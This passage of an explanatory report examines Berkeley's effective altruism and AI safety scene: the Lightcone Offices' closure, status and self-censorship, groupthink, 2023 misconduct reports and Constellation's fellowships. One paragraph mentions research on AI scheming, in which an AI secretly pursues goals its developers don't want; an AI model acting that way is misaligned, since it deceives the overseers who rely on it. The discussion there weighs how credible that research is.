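Apart from the question of who got in, Pace had doubts about the office as a way to build a community. He thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of each week there, and ideally half, to understand how the space was working, which took him away from Lightcone's other site. The office was also hard to experiment with, because Lightcone mostly had to leave people alone once it had promised them a desk. SERI MATS participants had come for two and a half months, but Pace would have preferred to meet them at a workshop of about four days and then invest in a smaller number.

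Pace was also disappointed by what people did with the space. He thought that few new projects came out of collaborations there, except between people with a long history together, and that users didn't have great ambitions for one another. He made exceptions for a series of mathematics talks, some practice sessions in framing problems, and teams working on shard theory, an account of how learning systems come to have values. If he was right, people had conversations but gained less from sharing a building than the office's founders had hoped.

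Pace also complained about careerism. More people at the office and at events seemed to want an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant, clever people, or had noticed that grants were easy to get. One user told him they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was working out how to be rewarded, because the newcomer's questions would sound the same either way. Another person came to the office looking for the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano (a leading alignment researcher). When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, they said they didn't know much about him, but that a colleague often used the phrase.

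Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each. He learned of several benefits he hadn't known about and came away more hopeful about building something similar in future. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* doesn't list those benefits, though it gives the case against the office at length. Pace was likely to hear about benefits because he was speaking to people who had been admitted and were about to lose a free office. People Lightcone had refused might have told him more about the drawbacks.

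One reader understood that the resident organisations had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone. If so, they valued working together enough to arrange it again at once. The evidence would be stronger if they had paid for the office with money they could have spent on something else.

### Why Lightcone closed the office

Habryka and Pace announced the closure on 26 January 2023, and the office shut on 24 March. They had first planned to move it to the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel that Lightcone had bought. The status problem alone wouldn't have stopped the move, since they could have charged for desks or changed the admission rules. Habryka's main objection was that the office was worth running only if EA, the rationalists and the alignment field were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and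 he no longer trusted that they were.

His doubts began before FTX fell, and the collapse greatly increased them. He saw the fraud as an extreme case of a wider willingness to mislead people and to justify aggressive plans by their expected results. He also thought people worried about AI had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and had probably sped up the technology they feared. The first nine of the 17 points in the October message are about AI development and alignment research, and the fifteenth mentions inner circles.

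Pace wanted to leave mainly because he thought the team could do something better with its time, whereas Habryka feared that supporting the community might do harm. Pace thought cost had little to do with the decision, and he expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying.

One critic couldn't see how an office in Berkeley contributed to most of the problems on Habryka's list, and objected that the explanation dwelt on harms and neglected benefits. Pace replied that a capable, charismatic person with terrible ethics could get in through good standing in EA, recruit talented people who hoped to do good, and lead them into something corrupt. He thought that if the office had existed five years earlier and Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, had asked to work there, Lightcone would have invited him. Bankman-Fried had spent years around EA, held the right sort of ethical views and had won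 the trust of respected members. Lightcone relied more and more on reputation, even though it was a poor test of character.

Another reader had assumed that Lightcone could keep out people with bad ideas, so faults elsewhere in EA wouldn't matter to the office. Pace answered that Lightcone had been trying to serve the whole EA community and couldn't decide alone who belonged to it. He compared the office to a well-run division of a company, where the staff are still helping the company even if it cheats its customers.

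### Charging for space at Lighthaven

Lightcone turned the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts conferences and programmes. Around the start of 2025, a reader asked why the team was putting so much effort into what looked like a more expensive version of the office it had closed. A team member replied that Lighthaven charges for most things, which makes the incentives and social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic". The experience had persuaded the team to charge whenever possible, even if that meant losing some arrangements that would have benefited everyone.

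The reasoning fits what went wrong at the office. Customers who pay for a room don't owe the host gratitude, and a host who turns them down because the room is taken isn't judging them. But prices exclude people without savings or a grant, and if funders pay, some of the old competition for approval may move to grant applications.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of charging, because Lightcone changed several things at once. Lighthaven has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the team, and brings in more people from neighbouring communities. Pace said it was close to the continuous festival of events and workshops he had wanted instead of an office. The claim about sycophancy comes from the landlord, and customers may disagree. The team still chooses the few residents, and a place among 15 people could carry more prestige than one among 100.

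### A looser hierarchy in Boston

In 2022, during an argument about whether American EA should move its centre to the East Coast, an organiser from the Boston area said that the Bay Area had a fairly clear status pyramid, in which access to the top workspaces marked who was in the elite circle. Boston, they said, was looser and more relaxed, mainly because it was a smaller hub and only a little because of its culture. They expected some of the same dynamics to appear once an office opened in Cambridge, across the river from Boston, and a clearer pyramid to form if Boston ever boomed as Berkeley had.

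This is one person's impression, but someone could check its two predictions separately. If a new office made Boston more hierarchical while the number of members stayed about the same, the office would be a likely cause. If the hierarchy appeared only as the community grew or large funders arrived, charging for desks would do little to prevent it. The EA Survey's satisfaction ratings by city don't help much with Berkeley's case, because the 2020 ratings predate the Lightcone Offices and the 2024 ratings came after they had closed. A before-and-after survey in Boston would need to include people who were refused a desk, since they are the most likely to notice a new divide between insiders and everyone else.

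## Interviews about status and self-censorship in Berkeley, 2023

Habryka and Pace decided who got in, and they described Berkeley's hierarchy from that position. In February 2023, about a month before their office shut, a visitor came to Berkeley to ask other community members about the hierarchy, including young researchers who were not yet well known. A friend had mentioned "corrupting forces" in the Bay Area, and the visitor wanted to investigate them.

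The visitor interviewed fewer than ten people formally and talked more casually with about 30. Most had some involvement in AI alignment. The prepared questions covered times people had found it hard to voice an opinion, topics they found hard to think clearly about because of social pressure, anything in their EA community that alienated them, and their attitude to Berkeley's dominant narratives.

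### From notes to vignettes

The interviewer turned the notes into 23 short, anonymous vignettes based on the experiences of about ten people. Most of the characters have names from Shakespeare, and all are men, although some participants were women. The interviewer filled gaps with their own interpretations and then asked participants to correct the drafts. Some participants went through several rounds of corrections and others said little, so a few vignettes may reflect the interviewer's interpretations as much as the participant's experiences.

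Because months passed before publication, the interviewer also recorded whether participants still agreed with what they had said. They stood by 11 of the vignettes, agreed more strongly with three, agreed less with six, and no longer endorsed the other three. Five of the nine that lost support are about holding back opinions in professional settings. In one, a researcher called Cleon suspects that the field overvalues research that outsiders can easily evaluate, but he rarely says so because he worries people will think he has something to hide.

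These ratings are unusual and useful, but hard to interpret, because someone who no longer endorses a story about keeping quiet may have started speaking up or may have dropped the opinion they were withholding.

### Five experiences

Hamlet, a young AI safety researcher, avoids asking questions that might sound stupid. He came to Berkeley to find mentors and collaborators, and he fears they would dismiss him if he seemed dim. So he says little and occasionally makes a sophisticated remark. The participant later agreed with this account less strongly. If many beginners behave like Hamlet, they lose much of what the city offers them, since the SERI MATS participant who learned so fast at the Lightcone Offices learned by talking to researchers. Hamlet's fear also had some basis. *About going to a hub*, advice from someone on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team, warned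 visitors that in some spaces they would hear a lot of frank discussion of talent.

Valentine runs into an established professional, who invites him to an after-hours party at an office. He hadn't known such parties existed. There he meets well-known alignment researchers whose ideas may help his work, and he compares the experience to a computer game in which talking to one character unlocks the next event. He still agreed with the account months later. Of the five experiences, this one depends most clearly on place, because someone living in Melbourne can't drop in on a party in Berkeley. But in 2023, the visitor who had encouraged others to spend a summer in Berkeley added a warning to *What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay over the summer!"?* (2022) that people who lack an easy way into the scene and aren't very extraverted may not benefit from going.

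Brutus, another young researcher, sees his friends as rivals for a limited number of opportunities. He minds when he isn't invited to a party, and feels tempted to build up his prestige when he would rather do good research. He worries that if he ignores prestige while others pursue it, he won't be able to catch up. His endorsement didn't change either. Habryka, who had much higher status, had reported similar worries about exclusion.

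Fang wants to consider whether EA is bad, and whether AI alignment work has done more harm than good. Most of his friends and colleagues are in EA, and he suspects that they would keep only superficial contact with him if he left to do something else. He notices himself avoiding the question, so he is trying to make friends outside the movement. Fang can't know how his friends would react, but his fear of losing them makes it much harder to conclude that EA is bad than that it is good. This pressure is stronger when a community makes up more of a person's life, and EA can make up more of it in Berkeley than in most places.

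Romeo, a recent graduate, arrives for an AI safety programme and feels in his first week that he has come home, after years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived. He too stood by his account. Three researchers describe a similar relief in *Abstracted Away* (2026). They felt alienated in mainstream AI research until they found a community of critical scholars at Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of them led a discussion there of a paper on eugenic ideas behind modern AI by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, prominent critics of EA. So this kind of relief doesn't depend on EA's ideas, and the wish to keep it may help explain why someone like Fang finds it hard to risk losing his friends.

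### How much of this is Berkeley?

The interviews can't show how common these experiences are. Three of the four questions were about difficulties, so someone who spoke freely and felt at home would have had little to contribute. The interviewer chose some vignettes because they might be representative and others because they were surprising, but didn't say which were which.

The interviews took place in February, three months after FTX collapsed. One participant describes how tiring and awkward it was to warn people after the collapse about members he distrusted. Some of the participants who later softened their accounts may have described February accurately at first, and the community may have become calmer by the time they reread them.

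A poll accompanied the vignettes to find out how many others recognised them. Its first version required people to look up and type the titles of the stories they related to. One reader said this felt like work and made them much less likely to answer. The interviewer then simplified the poll. No results appear in the discussion that followed.

The interviewer spoke to nobody in a second city, but one reader could compare Berkeley with other places. The reader had done related full-time work in Boston, Oxford and Washington, and had stayed in Berkeley for up to about six weeks at a time. At nearly every social event in Berkeley, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the reader's own office, and at any moment more than a quarter of the people there were talking about AI or EA. The reader hadn't experienced this in the other cities, and thought it amplified everything in the vignettes.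 The reader admitted that short working visits are bound to feel more intense than living somewhere. Still, the reader did similar work in all four places, so the comparison is better evidence about Berkeley than any of the 23 stories.

Another commenter felt lazy and stupid for a while after moving to the Bay Area. The feeling stopped when they went to the wedding of a friend from outside the community and were easily the most ambitious guest. They realised they had been comparing themselves with the cleverest and most driven people who would tolerate them. *Parallel Status Hierarchies* suggests that outside friends help because separate groups value different things, so most people can rank well in one of them. Someone who works and socialises with the same people has only one ranking to go by.

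A reader who recognised many of the stories offered several explanations and thought social awkwardness was the most underrated. Many members are awkward and come from countries with different ideas about how direct to be, so they may mistake clumsiness for contempt. The reader also thought that senior people often misjudge their own standing. One vignette describes a high-status man, called King Lear, chatting at a party about tricks for gaining influence. The reader guessed that he probably felt insecure and had no idea how he was affecting younger people. The participant who told the story later said that it wasn't representative of Berkeley.

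Recruitment can also hurt people. Organisations say they urgently need talented people to work on the world's most important problem, but they reject most applicants. Rejection feels much the same in Warsaw as in Berkeley, but in Berkeley the applicant may meet the successful candidate socially within days.

*Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley* is an anonymous account of about two months spent among the city's rationalists in early 2017. The experience was mostly good, but the writer saw a clear pecking order among people who claimed to be above such things. When the writer expressed unease about a respected member, others asked "Why do you think that?" in a tone that assumed the writer was wrong. One reply pointed out that events and circles of friends were already full, so a newcomer could get in only if someone else dropped out. Crowding like this can lead hosts to leave people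 out without looking down on them.

Several readers found the essay too vague to judge, and its writer had falsified a quarter of the personal details to stay anonymous. One reader who had never been to the Bay Area got the same bad feeling from about half of the self-described rationalists they had met, which suggests that the problem wasn't only local.

### Does closeness narrow opinion?

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) defines groupthink as the tendency of a group of similar people to settle on shared assumptions too quickly and suppress alternatives. Politeness can contribute to it. In the vignettes, Othello suspects that a friend's job at an AI company could help to end civilisation, but he doesn't press the point because he is unsure and values the friendship. Taurus has doubts about Google's support for Anthropic but doesn't share them with friends who work there, partly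 because he may apply for a job himself. If enough people do the same, everyone hears mostly agreement and assumes that doubts like their own are rare.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports what looks like a case of this. About 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause were asked about the movement's shift towards longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future. About 30% thought the shift was positive and 35% disagreed, but respondents had predicted much more support. Rethink Priorities objected that in its own larger samples, the most engaged members gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. If those samples are more representative, the predictions may have been more accurate than they looked. The survey also covered people throughout the movement, so it is evidence about what EAs believe about one another rather than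 about Berkeley.

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, argues that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, they can mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can come to dominate the field. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand an AI model by studying its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

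The example shows the influence of funding better than that of geography. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics outside the Bay Area, have described how university researchers who study language were taking up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to. Those researchers didn't have to move to Berkeley to do this. Google DeepMind was also pulling back from some of this work the week the article appeared, so researchers in the field could still change their minds.

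*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives a similar warning about research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers who hoped for a result read too much into anecdotes. It also notes that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community wrote most of the papers that claimed to find scheming. That is a reason for outsiders to check the claims, but it doesn't show that they were wrong, since people who read the same evidence may also agree because the evidence is good.

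Close contact has advantages for research. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it is far easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Colleagues who meet in person can also find mistakes in each other's work the same day, without waiting for publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

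In a 2022 discussion about visiting Berkeley, one EA argued that members should worry less about groupthink. The writer reasoned that people tend to do what they expect those around them to admire, so the most capable will do their best work only among others who can recognise it. The writer accepted that some of the resulting bubbles would get "stuck on crazy", but thought the successes would be worth it.

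That argument holds only if there are several bubbles, so that one can go wrong without the others making the same mistake. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* makes a related point about the Wright brothers, who could attempt powered flight despite long odds while most of their contemporaries took more cautious approaches. A field in which most researchers depend on one large funder has less of this protection, however many cities they live in.

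### City, forum or funder

The best-known study of how the AI safety field forms its beliefs is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They began it in spring 2022 by looking at what AI safety funders were paying for. They argue that overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace this community through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, some of which offered up to $1 million. A student can take part in all of these from anywhere, and the study contains little about cities.

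Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, adds that newcomers with no ties to EA still have to pass through institutions that its ideas have shaped. She asks whether those ideas could crowd out other views, but leaves the question open.

The most detailed figures on insularity also suggest that it extends beyond Berkeley. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It sorted researchers by whether their papers used the vocabulary of AI safety or of AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased software. Among researchers with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics specialists.

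AI safety and AI ethics are almost equally inward-looking, although AI ethics isn't known for clustering in Berkeley. Some of this is ordinary specialisation, like that between heart surgeons and dermatologists. The study counted 9,634 authors who had written only on safety, several times the estimated size of the AI safety field, so many of them probably have no connection to EA or its hubs. It left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the Berkeley community publishes.

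Some of the pressure in the vignettes comes from the website LessWrong. Adrian develops ideas through metaphor and free association, then rewrites them with citations and orderly arguments before posting there, because he expects readers to dismiss the original versions. Commenters disagreed about whether this was a problem. One was proud of a community that pushed people to argue clearly. Another called the rewriting a form of lying, because it hides how the writer reached the belief. A third replied that science works well because people began arguing about evidence instead of intuitions. Readers could feel the same pressure as Adrian wherever they lived, and one said that even writing a comment intimidated them.

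Adrian has also gotten odd looks at Berkeley parties for bringing up consciousness and the foundations of morality, and has become more reserved in person. So both the city and the forum can discourage people from speaking openly. It takes more effort in Berkeley than in a city like Leeds for a LessWrong reader to spend an evening with people who have never heard of the site.

Money connects people across cities. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving had committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so depending on it doesn't always prevent criticism, though a journalist may have more freedom than a researcher whose next project needs a grant. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers share their materials publicly and document their methods so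 that outsiders can challenge their work. This could reduce the field's reliance on personal trust without requiring anyone to move.

Moving to another city wouldn't help everyone who keeps quiet. Thurio used to work for an AI organisation whose management he thought was terrible, but he criticises it only mildly when people ask. This is partly because he doubts he could find equally useful work outside EA and doesn't want to alienate people in a field he compares to a tiny village. He later endorsed this account less strongly. If he moved from Berkeley to London, many of the people who might hire him would still know his old employer.

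## Work, shared housing and dating in the Bay Area: the misconduct reports of 2023

In the Bay Area, members of these communities may live with colleagues, date one of them and spend weekends with the rest. There are good reasons for this, since sharing a house makes rent affordable and people often fall in love with people they already know. But trouble in one relationship can then spread to the others, so a member who criticises an old employer may risk housing and friendships as well as a job. In February and March 2023, two American news organisations published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in these communities.

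### A housemate who advises the funder

Nadia, a hypothetical 24-year-old researcher, has a six-month grant and rents a room in a Berkeley house with five other people in AI safety. One of them, Tom, advises the fund that pays her. He politely asks her out, and she would rather say no.

Turning down a stranger would be awkward for a minute, but turning down Tom could affect her income. Her grant runs out in four months, and the fund will probably ask Tom about her work because he knows it best. He may not intend to punish her, but she can't be sure of that, and he can't tell whether she would feel free to refuse. If he later behaves badly and she complains, their housemates will have to decide whom to believe, and some of them want grants too. If she moves out, she needs a deposit just as her income becomes uncertain, and she loses the dinners where she hears about jobs.

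The fund could require Tom to stay out of decisions about his housemates. That would protect Nadia's application from him, but it wouldn't give her another place to live, and the colleague who takes over may be a regular guest at the house.

A woman who had spent seven years in a mostly male part of EA described a similar situation in 2023. She had moved to the Bay Area for a PhD, where a couple of people controlled access to shared offices, networking events and the extra funding she needed because of health problems. As far as she knew, they were all men, and at least one had respectfully shown romantic interest in her. For a while, it felt as if every senior researcher she approached for mentorship tried to date her, then avoided her when she declined. This seriously harmed her career. She reported none of it because no individual had clearly behaved inappropriately, and her field had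 so few women that she didn't expect to stay anonymous.

The gender ratio alone can produce some of this. In a community of 70 men and 30 women, if everyone asks out one person of the other sex each year, the average woman receives more than two invitations a year and the average man receives one about every two years. Even if every invitation is polite, a woman looking for mentors has to deal with far more of them than a man does.

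### What the women alleged

In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women connected to EA alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The magazine interviewed more than 30 current and former members and people who lived among them. It checked the women's accounts against documents from the time and with others who were involved or had heard about the events soon afterwards. Much of the alleged abuse took place in the Bay Area, but the women also described incidents in three other states and overseas. Many asked for anonymity because so few people controlled the jobs they might want.

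One woman in San Francisco said that men at informal EA gatherings had tried three times in a year to recruit her into polyamorous relationships, in which people openly have several partners. She said they shamed or pressured her when she declined. Another woman was 22 and still in college when she attended a dinner in New York in 2018. She said a prominent man in AI, nearly twice her age, told her there that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge.

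The most detailed Bay Area case concerned a San Francisco house where about a third of the residents were effective altruists. In late 2021 a woman accused her former boyfriend, who ran the house with a female co-leader, of sexual misconduct. The co-leader, who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. He denied both women's allegations. The police confirmed they had received two reports but wouldn't say what they had done about them. According to both women, the other residents turned against the co-leader.

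The residents discussed the allegations in a shared document. One wrote that perhaps 1 to 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, which implied a 27 to 96% chance of living with someone who had done something horrible. Those figures are right for about 31 housemates chosen at random, but they gave the residents no information about the man they needed to judge, whom two women had accused.

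An EA in the house then suggested a mediator, a product manager known among members for handling such disputes. The co-leader recalled the mediator saying that they should never go to the police. The mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words and that she believed the women. She said she often advises against involving the police because it can retraumatise people. In another dispute, she advised both sides while dating the accused man, although she didn't consider it an official mediation.

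EA groups already had guidance for such cases. In *Mediation for bullying, sexual harassment and other community problems*, Julia Wise (2021) had told them that people disagreed about using mediation when one side has much more power, and that in some cases the two sides shouldn't meet face to face. Wise worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) on the community health team, which deals with complaints about members' conduct.

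Bloomberg's report followed in March and covered rationalists and AI safety researchers as well as EAs. It was based on interviews with eight women, and *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, quotes its conclusion that harassment and abuse were "distressingly common". Many of the women came for the ideas and then became immersed in a social life of parties at group houses. Some of the eight may also have spoken to TIME, so adding the two totals could count people twice.

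The EA Forum discussion *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes the account of a woman who had heard stories of misconduct by male leaders. Her peers told her these were minor flaws compared with the threat from AI. She later dated an AI researcher, who she alleges committed sexual misconduct against her, and she filed a report with the San Francisco police. Her peers' excuse came from their beliefs about their work, so people in London could have made it just as easily.

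### Replies from CEA and from members

CEA's community health team said TIME had given an inaccurate picture of how it and the wider community respond to such behaviour. It said it had already banned some of the accused from its events, had offered help to people who didn't reply, and hadn't known about some of the incidents. About a year earlier, it had decided not to admit the man from the San Francisco house to future events. He had last attended one of its conferences about five years before. CEA had no say over who lived in a private house or came to parties there.

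For seven years, Wise had handled about 20 complaints a year, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. She asked TIME how anyone could tell "what is a community problem versus what is a Bay Area problem". Without a membership list, she couldn't say whether misconduct was more common in EA than elsewhere.

Several members argued that there was almost no evidence that sexual misconduct was more common in EA than elsewhere. One pointed out that about 6,000 people had attended EA conferences in 2022, roughly the number of undergraduates at Yale, which lists 20 to 30 staff who coordinate its response to sexual misconduct. Another said that one of the accused men didn't consider himself an EA. Others replied that EA has more risk factors than most communities because it is young and mostly male, many members share houses, and many run small projects with money from someone they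 know socially. Some members thought polyamory led to more propositions, because people who already had partners could still make them. Others thought the risk came from anyone looking for new partners, polyamorous or not.

*Effective altruism and the adjacent communities has a sexism problem* (2026) rejects comparison with other groups as a defence, because EA aims to do the most good it can, not to match the average. That is a good reason to act whatever the rate of misconduct, but finding out whether living in a hub makes misconduct more likely still requires a comparison.

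### The case of a British trustee

One of TIME's allegations led to an outside investigation. A woman said she had travelled to Britain for a job interview arranged by an influential EA, only to find that he expected her to stay at his home, where he made a sexual remark about himself. Later that month, Zabel, Beckstead and the other remaining trustees of Effective Ventures UK announced that the man was a fellow trustee and that a law firm would investigate. Effective Ventures was a pair of British and American charities that then included CEA. A member who defended the man said that he and the woman had been friends and had agreed to be unusually frank with each other, and that he took on his recruiting role only later.

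In 2024, Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* reported that the two boards had unanimously concluded that Owen's sexual misconduct caused substantial harm, some of which he should have foreseen. They barred him from their events and shared offices for two years, except for meetings to which an office member had invited him. He accepted that his actions were wrong and said the findings gave a broadly accurate impression, but he disputed that he had kept contacting a woman after she asked him to stop.

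Overlapping roles also affected the handling of the complaint. When someone told Wise about the trustee's behaviour in 2021, he was her friend. One of the people she told about some of her concerns was also a trustee at the time. Wise later wished she had contacted a woman the trustee believed he had made uncomfortable, and had warned her own colleagues sooner and more clearly.

Members disagreed about how much Tom's intentions mattered. One woman thought he was clumsy rather than predatory, and said he had once helped her get out of a manipulative situation. Another member replied that people who mean well but underestimate their power may cause more of the harm than deliberate predators do.

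### New rules and an early test of them

Some funders had rules on conflicts of interest before 2023. *Request for Feedback* presents a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety research among other projects. Existing rules kept fund members out of decisions about any organisation that employed their partner. The draft also covered past relationships. A fund member whose relationship with an applicant had ended more than a year earlier could still take part in the decision, but the fund would publish the connection when it made the grant. A reader objected that publishing these connections could damage people's reputations and discourage applications. Open Philanthropy's policy, described in *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, applies to all its staff and covers grant decisions, gifts and personal investments.

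Under reform proposals from July 2023, a grantmaker could protect their privacy by saying "I have a conflict here" and stepping aside without giving a reason. Tom could then withdraw from reviewing Nadia's application without telling the fund that he had asked her out. The proposals also included grading conflicts, with housemates and coworkers as moderate and current partners as high.

After the trustee's case, Effective Ventures began consulting the community health team before appointing board members and made its background checks more thorough, and the team revised its own procedures. Campaign groups have also published rules. PauseAI's *Sexual harassment policy*, for example, lists responses ranging from an informal conversation to a permanent ban, and lets anyone affected bring a supporter to discussions.

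*Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) covers what that organisation did and states that it isn't a complete account of how people changed. In 2026, a former CEA employee wrote that she had been raped outside work and that a colleague had circulated a document containing a sexualised account of the rape. At least 11 people in the organisation of about 50, including the chief executive, eventually had access to it. She said that nobody took steps to protect her for nine months, and that managers told the community health team to leave the matter to the human resources staff.

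An outside investigator appointed by CEA's board concluded that this was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The investigator found no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and ignored it. Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, apologised for harm that he and others had caused by what they did and what they failed to do. The colleague left. CEA hired an experienced human resources manager and introduced a policy on personal relationships at work.

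The former employee doubted that another policy would help. CEA had already updated its rules after an earlier case. A clearer reporting channel would also have changed little, at least in her case, because several of the people whose job was to receive complaints had been sent this document directly and already had the evidence.

### Is the Bay Area the cause?

If complaints matched the Bay Area's 6% share of EA Survey respondents, about one of the 20 that Wise received each year would have come from there. TIME's cases were far more concentrated in the Bay Area, but the region also had a higher share of the most engaged respondents, about 15% in 2019. Reporters also find cases through introductions, and one woman in TIME's report had connected its journalist with people who knew about another case, so a city where the women know one another can look worse than one where nobody has talked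 to a journalist.

CEA didn't break down its complaint total by city, and unreported cases would distort any comparison even if it had. The former employee said many women in the community had told her about harassment they hadn't reported to the community health team. A member familiar with EA in Germany and the Netherlands was about 90% confident that groups there were safer than the Bay Area's, but had no figures.

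The two outside investigations that led to findings both concerned British organisations. Those organisations had boards that could hire an investigator, which a San Francisco group house doesn't, so this doesn't mean Britain is more dangerous. The two cases show that overlapping roles can cause harm even without Berkeley's social scene. The trustee was both a host and a source of jobs, and the CEA employee worked in the same office as the man who had harassed her.

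About as many EAs live in London as in the Bay Area. If having many members in one city were enough to produce these reports, London should have had a similar set, although American journalists were less likely to look for them there. The Bay Area differs in its group houses and the wealth of its technology industry. *Silicon Valley's Rabbit Hole Problem*, a joint account by several women, places the abuse they describe in the region's technology world, particularly AI, and says it isn't an attack on EA. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *California Tech Elite and OnlyFans Star Linked to 'Default Consent' Sex Parties* relayed a similar concern that private parties could put professional pressure on women in AI, but noted that this didn't establish that anyone had been coerced.

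Men outnumber women across EA, so the gender ratio can explain a difference between cities only if the ratio also differs between them. The imbalance does mean that problems with overlapping roles fall mostly on women. Conferences can create the same overlap for a weekend. *I'm a 22-year-old woman involved in Effective Altruism* describes a man who said he had booked a one-to-one meeting because he found the other person attractive. It also repeats a friend's story that some men in the Bay Area had ranked the local EA women they wanted to sleep with.

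Overlapping roles and control over money are more likely to be the direct causes, because they appear in both the British and Californian cases. Clustering makes the overlaps more common and harder to escape. Nadia could turn Tom down more easily if she had a separate landlord and a funder who had never met him, even if she stayed in Berkeley.

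## Constellation, in-person fellowships and burnout in 2026

Since the Lightcone Offices closed in 2023, Constellation has been the main office in Berkeley where people from different AI safety organisations work side by side. It belongs to a nonprofit that aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Constellation places people in jobs, helps organisations start and grow, and holds events for the field. Its website lists 33 staff, including an executive chef. Nicole Ross, the interim chief executive, previously worked at CEA, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving.

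People from nonprofits, universities, AI companies, think tanks and governments use Constellation's office. In an employer profile on The Impact Job, a recruitment site, Constellation said it had more than 200 users a week, and elsewhere it advertises more than 300. Even if the AI safety field is three times as large as the 2025 estimate of 1,100 people, 300 would be nearly a tenth of it. Some visitors don't work in AI safety, though, such as officials who come for a briefing.

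### Getting a desk

Lightcone's desks were free, whereas Constellation charges for workspaces, according to Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*. But paying is not enough to get a desk at Constellation, which offers ongoing access to "select individuals and teams" and runs an incubator that gives new organisations office space. A desk there is therefore still a sign of approval, as it was at Lightcone.

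People who don't work for an organisation in the building mostly get in through a temporary programme. Constellation runs two fellowships itself and a third programme, the Generator Residency, with Kairos, a group that supports newcomers to AI safety. The residency is for "generalists", who recruit, manage and organise instead of doing research. All three programmes take place in Berkeley.

| Programme | Who it is for | Length | Pay | Other support |
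|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra Fellowship | People moving into AI safety research or policy | 5 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month for computing (technical fellows), mentors, help finding a job |
| Visiting Fellowship | People already working full-time on AI safety | 3–6 months | None | Housing, travel, meals |
| Generator Residency | Generalists | 3 months | $6,000 a month | Housing, travel, project budgets, mentors, help finding a job |

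Constellation doesn't allow remote participation in its Visiting Fellowship and expects fellows to be in the office at least three days a week on average. It says this is because working in person with more than 100 researchers and experts is one of the main benefits. Constellation designed the programme for people who haven't spent much time at the office, to make visits easier for those from outside the Bay Area. Fellows can stay for up to six months in any two years, so those who want to keep working there have to find another way in, such as a job with a resident organisation.

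The lack of a stipend matters little to visiting fellows whose employers keep paying them. For others, Constellation may arrange a paid residency or help them look for funding. It also helps with visas. Free housing in Berkeley is less useful to fellows whose children are at school in another country.

### From a fellowship to a job

Aryan Bhatt was an Astra fellow and worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This led to a job at Redwood, where he now runs a team, and he is also an Astra mentor. Michael Chen spent his fellowship working with METR, which evaluates AI models, and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. A scenario they started there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, and they went on to help found the AI Futures Project.

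Bhatt's and Chen's employers had months to watch them work as fellows before offering them jobs. An applicant in another city has to show the same ability through a CV and a few interviews.

Fellows also get to know funders. In Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, 13 of the 34 strategy and governance mentors work at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Fellows with these mentors get regular advice from someone who knows what the funder wants to support, which would be hard to get in Leeds. But they may hesitate to criticise the funder's priorities.

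Over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, and the recruitment notice *Astra Fellowship* calls the programme a pipeline into such work. But Constellation looks for people who want a career in the field and selects among them, so many fellows would probably have found such jobs anyway. To learn what the months in Berkeley add, Constellation would need to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

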